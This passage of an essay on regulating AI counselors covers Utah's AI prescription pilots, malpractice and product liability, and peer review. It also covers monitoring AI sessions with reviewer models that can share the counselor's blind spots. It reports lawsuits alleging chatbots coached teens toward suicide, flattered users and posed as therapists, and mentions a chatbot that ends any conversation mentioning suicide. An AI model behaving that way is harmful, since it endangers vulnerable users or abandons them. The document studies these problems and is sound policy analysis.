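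The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, as saying that patients' medical history or situation has often changed when they return after six months. Smith gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

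The state had good reason not to stop phase one, since a physician checked the AI system's decisions before they affected any patient. But this didn't address the board's main worry, renewals without a physician's assessment, which the state intends to allow in phase three. Consulting some physicians was also no substitute for consulting the board, which could have objected before the state committed itself. Perrone reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program.

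The pressure did change the trial. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a pharmacy database leaves out blood test results, blood pressure readings and doctors' notes. It might not show, for example, that a patient taking an SSRI had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make that drug risky. The memo also concedes that this information matters most in long-term illness, where Doctronic works.

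In the state's defense, ordinary refills are often less careful than the board's letter implied. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a long list of requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can provide an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record could exclude people who most need the service. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note why any patients declined both.

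The office's argument that full records would add only modest protection is weaker. It reasoned that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memo it asks for current laboratory results before the system renews three drugs on the list, two blood thinners and another drug that prevents clots. It also proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, point out that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

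The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, which meets regularly and gives feedback on new proposals. The state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 of them and to give its opinion on several long-term ways to regulate medical AI. One of these combines training that the FDA would evaluate, a "digital residency" that the state would monitor, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. This plan, which is so far only an option on a slide, is close to the residency in Bressman's proposal.

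### Lessons for counseling

Prescription renewal is unusually easy to supervise. A human clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose, the AI system can only continue that treatment or refer the patient, and the patient can usually wait for a reviewer. A counselor, by contrast, makes many small decisions in an hour, often without a plan that anyone else has approved. Even a perfect record in Utah would therefore be weak evidence that an AI system could counsel people without supervision.

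In counseling, the closest counterpart to renewing a prescription would be helping clients with work a human therapist has already prescribed, such as the sleep diaries and other guided exercises in the first stage of the license sketched earlier. A state could limit the first trial to a list of such exercises, as Utah limits Doctronic to a list of drugs.

A trial of AI counseling would also need a substitute for the pharmacist. In Utah, a pharmacist who knows the patient may notice a problem that both the AI system and a Doctronic physician missed. A client who talks to an AI counselor at home has no comparable person unless the trial provides one. A human clinician could call each client halfway through, ask how they were doing, and check whether they had told the AI system the same things.

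Such a trial would take longer than planned for in Utah's contracts. Recruiting 250 clients would take nearly four months if they enrolled at the pace of Doctronic's completed renewals. With eight weeks of counseling and a check six months later, the last clients to join would finish almost a year after recruitment began. The trial would therefore take up the whole first term before the AI system had treated anyone without close review.

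Counselors may eventually learn more from Legion's trial than from Doctronic's, because Legion's AI system has to recognize suicidal thoughts and mania in conversation. The overall agreement rate will be a poor measure of that skill, since most people renewing an antidepressant will not be in crisis. If 10 of the first 250 patients are suicidal and the system escalates all 10, its true miss rate for suicidal patients could still be about one in four, because 10 cases are too few to rule that out. The state should publish how many patients needed a hard stop and how many of them the system caught, and have clinicians interview some of the patients it cleared.

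## Malpractice liability and insurance

Licensing lets a state stop a careless counselor from practicing, but it doesn't compensate clients who have already been harmed. They have to sue for malpractice, and the counselor's insurer usually pays. In theory, the prospect of a lawsuit also makes counselors more careful.

### What a client must prove

To win a malpractice claim, a client must prove that the counselor owed them a professional duty, which normally begins when the two agree to work together. The client must also prove that the counselor breached the standard of care, which usually requires another clinician's testimony, and that the breach caused harm a court can measure in money, such as lost earnings, further treatment or suffering.

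Suits over talk therapy are especially hard to win. Counselors work from many theories, so a defendant can often find a respected expert who would have said the same thing to the client. In surgery, some acts are wrong under any approach, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient. A client who sues also has to let the other side read the therapy records.

Causation is even harder to prove, because many clients were in danger before they met the counselor. Suppose 6% of a group of high-risk clients attempt suicide under competent counseling, and 10% under negligent counseling. Among 1,000 negligently treated clients, 100 will make an attempt, and 40 of those attempts are due to the negligence. For any one of the 100, there is a 40% chance that negligence was the cause. Civil courts generally require proof that negligence more likely than not caused the harm, so without better evidence all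 100 would lose if they sued.

In one of the best-known malpractice suits, Rafael Osheroff, a physician with severe depression, sued Chestnut Lodge, a Maryland hospital that had treated him for about seven months in 1979 with intensive psychotherapy and no antidepressants. He got worse there, then recovered within a few months at another hospital that gave him medication. The two sides eventually settled. Osheroff's evidence was unusually good, since few clients can show so clearly what a different treatment would have done for them.

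### The supervisor's share

A client harmed by a trainee can often sue the supervisor or the clinic too. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. A supervisor can also be personally negligent, for instance by giving a beginner a case that is too difficult. In *Andrews v. United States*, a federal appeals court held the government liable in 1984 after a physician assistant at one of its clinics began a sexual relationship with a patient he was counseling. The supervising doctor had heard about the misconduct and failed to investigate it properly.

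A supervisor may observe only 2.5% of a trainee's sessions. Vicarious liability covers the sessions the supervisor doesn't observe, while personal negligence depends on what the supervisor knew or should have found out.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI, since an AI system is not an employee and a court cannot find it negligent. A Canadian tribunal dealt with this problem simply in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay because the chatbot was part of its website.

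### How insurance spreads the cost

American counselors commonly carry insurance that pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. It often costs them a few hundred dollars a year or less, while some obstetricians pay more than $100,000.

Insurers can charge so little because claims against counselors are rare and mostly unrelated to one another. Suppose 1 counselor in 500 faces a claim each year, at an average cost of $100,000 including legal fees. That averages $200 per counselor, and the insurer adds something for expenses and profit. An insurer with 10,000 counselors would expect 20 claims a year and would get more than 30 in only about 1% of years. It can therefore predict fairly well how much money to keep in reserve.

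Malpractice premiums depend mainly on profession, location and the amount of coverage, so a careful counselor and a careless one may pay about the same. Insurance makes an injured client more likely to be paid, but it also removes much of the financial reason to be careful.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve care?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and there is little evidence that the risk of being sued improves care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review in JAMA by Michelle Mello, Michael Frakes and colleagues, covered 37 studies of whether care is better where clinicians face a greater liability risk. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability risk, and the other five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. Even in obstetrics,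 where liability costs are among the highest in medicine, 9 of 16 studies found no significant association.

Part of the explanation may be that few injured patients sue, so a doctor will probably not face a claim for any one careless act. Localio and colleagues (1991) matched medical records from New York hospitals with malpractice claims and estimated that about 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim.

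The review does not show that liability is useless, because most of its studies compared stronger liability with weaker liability, not with none, and 28 of the 37 covered only hospitals. A later study, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022), found that after five states capped damages between 2003 and 2005, preventable injuries in their hospitals gradually became more common than in comparison states. It is one study against many null results, but it bears directly on proposals to cap what patients of an AI provider can recover in damages.

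Claims can also improve care by showing what goes wrong. In the 1980s, American anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on closed claims. Many of the worst injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring might have caught, and the profession adopted monitoring standards. Injuries and insurance premiums fell, though better equipment was arriving anyway. A similar collection of claims against AI counselors would be useful, especially because each file could include the full transcript.

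### Deterring a company

A language model has no savings, career or reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit can influence only the people who build and sell it. They may respond better than an individual counselor would, because they can calculate the cost of a fault and correct it for every client at once.

Malpractice liability doesn't always give a company enough financial reason to make an AI counselor safer. Suppose the counselor has a million clients and seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, at $1 million in harm each. If only two sue and both recover the full amount, the company pays $2 million. A $5 million repair would cost the company more than it saved, even though it would prevent $100 million in harm. Complete transcripts may encourage more people to sue, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that the AI caused their harm. A company with a million clients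 would at least have enough data to show whether one version led to more crises than another.

Liability could also make an AI counselor too cautious. Doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests, and a company with the same fear might have its system end any conversation that mentions suicide, as the chatbot Tess does. A human counselor who did that could face a claim for abandoning the client. Whether the company would face one depends on the kind of law a court applies.

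### Malpractice and product liability

An injured client could sue over an AI counselor as if it were a clinician or as if it were a product. Malpractice law covers how a clinician treated one person, while product liability law covers how a company designed and described something it sold to many people.

| | Malpractice | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct a court judges | The clinician's, with this client | The company's, through the product's design and warnings |
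| What the claimant must show | A professional duty, care below the standard, and harm that resulted | A defective design or inadequate warning, and harm that resulted |
| Is carelessness necessary? | Yes | Not always, since some states impose strict liability for defects |
| Typical evidence | Session records and another clinician's opinion | Test results, internal messages and possible safer designs |
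| Main difficulty in counseling | Showing that the sessions caused the harm | The same, plus showing that a conversation is a product |

Product liability also mostly compensates physical injury and property damage. An AI counselor could plausibly lead a client to become more depressed or grow apart from friends, and that client may have no physical injury to show.

The two approaches can lead to opposite results. Suppose again that human crisis counselors seriously mishandle 4% of conversations and an AI system mishandles 2%. Under malpractice law, every client whose conversation the AI mishandled could argue that a competent counselor would have done better in that conversation. A court judging the design might find it reasonable because it is safer than human counselors. But if the company could have halved the AI's rate again with an inexpensive change, the same court might find the design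 defective.

### Suits over chatbots and suicide

Most of the chatbot suits rely on product liability and ordinary negligence. The first wrongful-death case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been talking to invented characters on Character.AI. She alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as, among other things, a licensed psychotherapist (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025).

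The company argued that the chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case continue, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Garcia's lawyers had cited a precedent that nonhumans don't have free speech rights (Psychiatric Times, 2026). The 1983 case involved a cat whose owners charged people to hear it talk.

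Conway also allowed the product liability claims because they concerned design features of the app, and in July 2025 the court refused the defendants an early appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). *Garcia* never reached a verdict. It and four related suits settled in principle in January 2026 on confidential terms, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes a joint statement in which the company and the families' lawyers praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. Other companies learn little about what went wrong from a confidential settlement, though it may compensate a family well.

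The largest group of cases is against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer, the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A human counselor's lawyer might also argue that the client was already at risk. The referrals are a weaker defense, because a counselor who repeatedly told a client to get help but kept giving dangerous advice in between would still have breached the standard of care. It is for the court to decide whether ChatGPT did that.

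In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move, while Adam's father opposed it. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blame features such as ChatGPT's memory for personal details, its human-like empathy, its flattery and its constant availability. A counseling company might advertise all of these except the flattery. A court would have to decide whether a feature such as memory helped a client or kept a lonely person talking, and the same feature could do both.

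*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people or families sued on October 14 and that their lawyers expect the suits to join the coordinated proceeding. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI could not easily blame an earlier illness, although the lack of another known cause doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible.

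On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over safety claims they call unfounded. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public may not need to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death, and proving that is what makes individual claims so hard.

In a related case, a federal court is considering whether ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. A state court is considering the same question about his mother's death. In April a judge declined to pause the federal suit while the state case proceeds, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

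Google also faces suits over its Gemini chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes what appears to be the first wrongful-death case about Gemini. In November a 13-year-old girl's lawyers sued the company, alleging that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe disorders and helped her plan her suicide. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) lists claims for defective design, negligence and violation of California's new companion chatbot law. Such a statute can specify companies' duties, so courts need not work them out from older cases about machines and medicines.

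All of these cases could depend on whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and in May the National Law Review listed the question among several that courts had not settled. That month Google argued in another suicide case that a chatbot's constantly changing output is unsuitable for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google's argument is reasonable for individual replies, which nobody designs one at a time, but weaker for the decision to give a chatbot a memory or leave out a crisis alarm.

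Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that some courts avoid the general question by asking whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a warning or a safety mechanism. Even companies that eventually win may first have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments, which could be more useful than the verdict to a state designing a license.

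### The standard of care for an AI counselor

If a court treated an AI counselor's work as a service, it would need a standard of care. The obvious candidate is the standard for a reasonably competent human counselor, but the law doesn't hold everyone who listens to troubled people to that standard. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's supreme court ruled that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. A company that sells a general assistant could argue that its product is closer to a pastor than to a therapist.

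That argument is much weaker for a product that claims professional skill, since courts generally hold people to the skill they say they have. It is also weaker for a product that does a professional's work in detail. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a suit filed in October by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine and so in effect practiced medicine without a license. Causation may also be simpler in that case than in a suicide case, because doctors know the possible effects of stopping such a drug.

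A human standard of care could be too low in some respects. An AI system can recall every earlier session and check a list of warning signs before each reply, which no counselor can do reliably. If most AI counselors did this, it would be odd to excuse one that didn't on the grounds that a tired human might also have forgotten. A human standard could also be too high, for example if it required a text-only system to notice that a client had stopped washing. The best starting point is probably a competent human counselor working through the same medium, with higher expectations for tasks that software does better. A license could specify this standard before anyone was harmed.

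### Who pays under the proposals

Under the plan by Bressman and colleagues, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm while an AI system held a restricted license or performed riskier functions, according to Penn LDI. Developers would become liable as the system gained autonomy, for instance in lower-risk work.

It makes sense to hold clinicians liable when they approve every message, because they can prevent most harm, and not when they see none. Liability is harder to assign when they review only some. If a system holds 10,000 conversations a month and a clinician reads 5% of them, it would be unfair to hold the clinician responsible for the 9,500 they never saw. Clinicians might refuse to supervise on those terms, or accept without realizing what they had agreed to. It would be fairer to hold the clinician liable for ignoring an alert or approving a bad reply,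 and the developer liable for faults that a careful reviewer would probably have missed.

Under the Cicero Institute's bill, a licensed AI provider owes a professional duty to any patient who reasonably relies on a service it delivers, and can be sued. The provider must meet the standard of a reasonably prudent human clinician. A patient would therefore not have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product.

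But the bill would limit what many patients could recover. During the provisional period, it would cap non-economic damages, which cover suffering and similar losses, for companies that substantially complied with the law. Each state would set the amount. The cap would not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct, and damages for economic losses such as lost wages and medical bills would have no limit.

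The cap on damages for suffering would matter more in counseling than in most medicine, because so much of the harm is suffering. Suppose a teenager has a breakdown after bad advice, with $5,000 in treatment costs, no lost wages and suffering that a jury values at $400,000. A $250,000 cap would reduce the most the family could get from $405,000 to $255,000. A lawyer who works for a share of the award would then have less reason to take the case. Patients of a supervised system might never learn of the cap, because the bill requires a warning about it only for systems without routine human oversight.

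The institute defends the cap as a way to bring companies into the market. That is a fair aim, but the cap applies when the state knows least about a system's dangers. A state could instead attract companies by sharing the cost of large claims, without limiting patients' compensation.

Utah leaves patients' legal rights unchanged. Its agreement with Legion, for example, waives no liability or legal remedy if a patient is harmed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's pilot includes malpractice coverage for the AI system's decisions, according to *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a note by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. Courts often refuse to enforce such terms in health care. In 1963, California's supreme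 court invalidated a hospital's release form because a patient who needs treatment is in no position to bargain. A patient who reads the disclaimer may still believe it and never call a lawyer, so a state should forbid such disclaimers.

### Whether insurers will take the risk

The Cicero bill requires insurance because a right to sue is worth little against a company that can't pay. It gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example, but calls for the amount to reflect the number of patients. It also requires a bond of at least $50,000 and "tail" coverage, which pays for claims that arrive after a company has closed. Tail coverage is particularly important for young AI companies, many of which will fail before a client discovers an injury.

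The example limits are typical for a single human counselor and would cover only a small part of the losses if a shared fault harmed many people. If 1,000 clients each had a valid claim for $100,000, a $3 million policy would pay them $3,000 each, and the bond would add $50 each.

Shared faults also undermine the calculation that makes human counselors cheap to insure. Suppose an AI company has 100,000 clients and a 1% chance each year of a fault that causes those 1,000 claims. The average cost is $1 million a year, half the cost of insuring the 10,000 counselors in the earlier example. But a year in which the fault occurs costs $100 million. An insurer charging $1.5 million a year would need 67 years to collect that much, and the fault could occur in the first year.

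Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. In July a court ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The same trade publication ran the headline "Interest in AI Exclusions Growing With Omnipresent Risk". A counselor who uses an AI tool should therefore check whether their own policy still covers work done with it.

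Other insurers are willing to cover AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover for AI failures in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Doctronic pilot shows that at least one clinical AI company could get malpractice cover. An insurer that covers a system has good reason to test it first, require notice of updates and limit how many clients the system serves. The insurer's inspectors might do this better than a small state office, since their employer would lose money if they were wrong. But if a policy pays at most $3 million, the insurer has little reason to care whether a fault harms 30 people or 3,000.

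Mandatory insurance would also give insurers a veto over licenses, because a company nobody would insure could not get one. A state that didn't want to leave the decision to insurers could create a compensation fund, as Congress did for vaccine injuries in 1986 with a small tax on each dose. In the example above, a charge of $10 per client per year would cover the average cost of $1 million. The state would still have to guarantee the other $99 million in case the bad year came early.

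## Peer review and the monitoring of everyday practice

A malpractice suit begins after a client has been harmed. In peer review, practitioners look at one another's cases to find poor work earlier. Hospitals have formal procedures for this, but fully licensed counselors mostly have to arrange it themselves.

### What colleagues see of a counselor's work

Counselors usually review each other's work through case consultation. A counselor describes a difficult case to a colleague or a small group, leaving out the client's name, and the others suggest what to do. These peers have no authority over the treatment and, unlike a supervisor, usually no responsibility for it.

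Consultation has the same weakness as a trainee's weekly report, because the counselor chooses which cases to discuss. A counselor who has started meeting a client for dinner is unlikely to mention it. There is also little evidence on whether consultation helps clients. The review of supervision by Snowdon and colleagues, for example, excluded arrangements between peers.

A counselor in private practice who discusses one case with colleagues every two weeks gets advice on 26 cases a year, but the colleagues observe none of the sessions. An insurer may ask for case notes to check a bill, but the counselor writes those notes. At 1,000 sessions a year, a counselor could hold 30,000 sessions over a 30-year career without another professional seeing any of them.

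### Focused and ongoing review in hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires them to conduct a focused review whenever they grant a practitioner privileges for a new kind of work. According to its *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, no practitioner is exempt on the basis of experience or reputation, so even a famous surgeon who changes hospitals starts under review. The hospital must decide in advance how it will judge the work and how long the review will last. Reviewers may read charts, watch procedures or talk to colleagues.

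A concern about an established practitioner can also trigger a focused review. At UCSF, a university hospital system in San Francisco, the review may include coaching, and a colleague may observe the practitioner's work.

Everyone with privileges also undergoes ongoing review. The hospital collects data such as infection rates, patient complaints and samples of charts, and must examine them at least every 12 months, according to the Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*. A department chair or committee then decides whether the practitioner keeps each privilege, loses it or needs a focused review. Someone with qualifications essentially equal to the practitioner's should judge the quality of care.

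Hospitals often do these two reviews poorly. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) lists the ten most common problems with medical staff rules that the Joint Commission's inspectors found in 2025, and five concerned these reviews. Many hospitals used the same general figures for everyone, such as length of stay and how promptly doctors completed their records, and had no quality measures specific to psychiatry. Because late notes are much easier to count than bad advice, a counseling service could easily make the same mistake.

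### Confidential case conferences

Hospital committees also meet to discuss cases that went wrong or nearly did. Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues (2020) describe in *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* how a children's hospital at Stanford reorganized these meetings. Under the old system, committee members hesitated to blame close colleagues, and different specialties blamed one another.

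The hospital now has 12 committees that review about 207 cases a year. A case may come from an incident report, a patient's complaint or a list of events that always prompt a review. The committees look for problems in communication, teamwork and medical decisions without attributing them to individuals. If someone's competence is in doubt, a separate group that includes the person's department head and the leaders of the medical staff considers the question. It does so two to four times a year, and about seven other reviews a year concern behavior. About 5% of reviews therefore focus on an individual.

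Committee members generally agreed in a survey that the new process was not punitive. The hospital did not report what the people under review thought, or whether patients did better.

The law protects peer review discussions so that people will speak frankly. Otherwise, a surgeon who told colleagues "I waited too long" might have those words used as evidence in court. Every state except New Jersey has a statute that gives peer review records some protection from disclosure, according to Butler Snow's *A Fifty-State Survey of the Medical Peer Review Privilege*. A 1986 federal law shields participants from some lawsuits but does not keep their documents confidential. In 2005 Congress added a voluntary system for sharing patient safety data, according to *The Federal Lawyer* (2013).

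The legal protection of peer review records has limits. The Hospitalist reports that Florida's supreme court allowed disclosure of state-mandated safety reports, and that Pennsylvania's refused to protect documents prepared by a hospital's outside contractor. A company that hired an outside firm to review its AI counselor might have the same problem. Critics also object that secrecy lets committees go easy on friends and treat rivals harshly.

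The argument for keeping peer review secret is weaker for AI, because an AI system has no career to protect and fear will not stop it from admitting mistakes. But the company's staff might hold back. An engineer, for example, may hesitate to write "this version misses hints of suicide" if a client's lawyer could later read it. A state could keep these internal discussions out of court but require the company to report the number and type of errors to the licensing board. Clients should always be able to get their own transcripts.

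### Asking the client

Clients can report on how therapy is going even when nobody else observes it. In a progress feedback system, the client regularly fills in a short questionnaire, often before each session. More advanced systems compare the answers with the usual progress of earlier clients and warn the therapist if this client is doing much worse than expected.

Therapists are bad at noticing on their own when clients are getting worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists had to predict which of 550 clients would end up worse. They named three, but 40 got worse.

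Giving therapists feedback on their clients' progress helps a little. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), the largest meta-analysis, covered 58 studies and 21,699 patients. It found that feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, which means the average client whose therapist got feedback would end up better off than about 56% of clients whose therapists did not. Feedback also slightly reduced dropout.

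Some of those studies did not assign clients at random. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) combined only randomized trials, 30 in total, and found a similar overall effect of 0.14. The two analyses differ more on clients who were not making the expected progress, for whom the first found an effect of 0.17 and the second 0.29. An earlier review of 12 trials found no significant overall benefit. Even the small effects may be overestimates, because many studies measured success with the same questionnaire they used for feedback.

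One reason for the small effect may be that therapists ignore the reports. In a Dutch trial that de Jong and Conijn's team cites, only half of the therapists actively used them, and only those therapists' clients benefited. A warning may also achieve little unless the therapist knows how to respond. More encouragingly, *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* combined six trials with 131 therapists and found that their results differed less when they got feedback.

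An AI counselor could receive the client's answers before every conversation, so no report would go unread. But these studies were of human therapists, so they cannot show whether an AI would respond well to a warning.

The questionnaires would be more useful for monitoring the whole service. Suppose an AI counselor treats 2,500 new clients each quarter. If their average improvement fell by 0.1 standard deviations from one quarter to the next, the drop would be about three and a half times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. For a human counselor with 60 clients a year, chance could easily hide a drop of that size. The service would also have to contact clients who quit, since they no longer fill in questionnaires.

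### Software that rates sessions

A company can record every conversation its AI counselor holds, but people cannot read them all, so another model could read them first. The best recent evidence comes from *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models could rate fidelity, or how closely and competently a therapist follows a treatment method.

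The team had transcripts of 420 sessions between human therapists and people with serious mental illness, such as schizophrenia. Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the sessions on 60 yes-or-no items, such as whether the therapist had set an agenda. Both supervisors rated ten of those sessions, and their agreement score was 0.71 out of 1.

The researchers' preferred setup used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which had to find evidence in the transcript before giving each rating. Its agreement with the experts was 0.46. With equal weight given to items the experts passed and items they failed, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ratings that were too high and too low nearly canceled out, so its average rating was close to the experts' average. It could therefore be useful for tracking a whole service but unreliable for rating a single session.

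In a second test, the model scored cognitive behavioral therapy higher than supportive conversation on all five skills the therapy requires, and four of the differences were statistically significant. This is reassuring, but distinguishing therapy from supportive conversation is easier than distinguishing good therapy from bad.

These figures may understate what current AI can do. The researchers tested only small models that a clinic could run on its own computers, and larger commercial models might agree with experts more often. The transcripts also left out the therapist's tone of voice, which would not be a problem for an AI counselor that works by text. But the researchers chose the best of many setups using the same 30 sessions on which they reported the results, so the results probably overstate how well that setup performs. They advise against using the ratings to judge a clinician's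 competence without human review.

Another system ranks sessions for supervisors to review by urgency. In *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) combine the client's risk, symptoms and emotional swings with the therapist's inexperience into an urgency score. If the score is above 0.7, the supervisor gets an immediate alert with the relevant lines of the transcript. A score from 0.4 to 0.7 moves the session up the queue, and anything lower gets routine feedback.

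Suppose a client has a risk of 0.4 and symptoms of 0.5, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and shows no emotional swings. The formula scores the session 0.51 if the therapist is a novice with an experience rating of 0.3, but 0.36 if the therapist is a veteran with a rating of 0.9, so only the novice's session gets priority. For an AI counselor, experience could be measured by the number of similar clients whose cases humans have already reviewed.

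When the system detects suicidal thoughts in a session, it sends an alert regardless of the score. This is sensible but depends on accurate detection, and in a test on 22 sessions the system identified risk correctly in only 64%. The sessions were screening interviews with a virtual interviewer rather than therapy, and the answers counted as correct came from a program that searched the text for patterns, so the test did not show whether clinicians would agree with the system. The system analyzes a session in about ten seconds, but the alert cannot help the client until someone reads it.

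### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

A model that reviews an AI counselor may miss the same things the counselor does. Suppose a client writes, "People might be better off without me," and the AI counselor replies that their family surely loves them. The reply sounds kind, but it closes the subject before the counselor has asked about suicide. *First, Do No Harm* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a novice counselor's mistake. If both models have learned that reassurance is a good response to sadness, the reviewer will approve the AI counselor's reply.

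Xu and colleagues trained an AI supervisor to spot such mistakes, using 9,915 examples produced largely by AI. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the conversations, and GPT-4o improved the feedback and then checked its own improvements. Clinical experts defined the 15 types of mistake and corrected the examples that GPT-4o could not fix. This method teaches known mistakes efficiently, but it would rarely teach the supervisor to spot a mistake that both models treated as good counseling.

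Adding a second reviewing model doesn't necessarily help. When Pillai and colleagues asked two models which of two pieces of feedback a therapist could more easily act on, the agreement score was 0.48 between the models but only 0.15 among clinicians. The models may have shared a preference that many clinicians did not. Choosing a reviewing model from a different company should help somewhat, but models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

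People can measure a reviewing model's blind spot by reading some of the conversations it approved. Suppose an AI counselor holds 10,000 conversations a month, and 100 of them contain an important error, such as an invented fact or a missed warning sign. The reviewing model flags 200 conversations, 60 of which contain such an error. If people read only those 200, they will find the 60 with errors but not know that another 40 exist.

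If they also read a random 1,000 of the 9,800 unflagged conversations, they will find about four more errors. This suggests that the model misses about 40 errors a month and catches 60% of them overall. One month's sample gives only a rough estimate, since finding four errors is consistent with a catch rate from 38% to 85%. After six months at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 51% to 71%.

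Human ratings can also correct the average of a model's ratings. Pillai and colleagues did this with a method called prediction-powered inference. The model rates every session, experts rate a sample, and the average difference between their ratings in that sample is used to correct the overall estimate. One of the larger models overrated therapists. When it gave its rating before its reasons, its estimate of how often therapists met the standard was 24 to 28 percentage points above the corrected figures. The correction improves the overall estimate but does not identify which sessions the model rated wrongly.

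### A monitoring routine

Reviews of AI could follow the structure of the hospital procedures. Ongoing review would cover the whole service, and a bad result would trigger a focused review of one part of it. The table shows one possible routine for an AI counselor with 10,000 conversations a month. The numbers are illustrative, and a state would have to adjust them to the clients and the risks.

| Signal | Human check | When to act |
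|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicide, abuse or violence | On-call clinician responds immediately | One serious failure starts a focused review |
| Complaint from a client or relative | Clinician reads the conversations within a day | One credible report of serious harm starts a focused review |
| Client getting worse on questionnaires | Clinician contacts the client within a week | Average results fall by 0.1 standard deviations in a quarter |
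| Other flags from a reviewing model | Clinician reads all of them, about 200 a month | The number of confirmed errors doubles |
| No flag | Clinician reads a random 1,000 a month | Seven errors double the next sample, and ten stop new enrollment |
| Client quits | Someone calls a random 50 a month | One credible report of serious harm starts a focused review |

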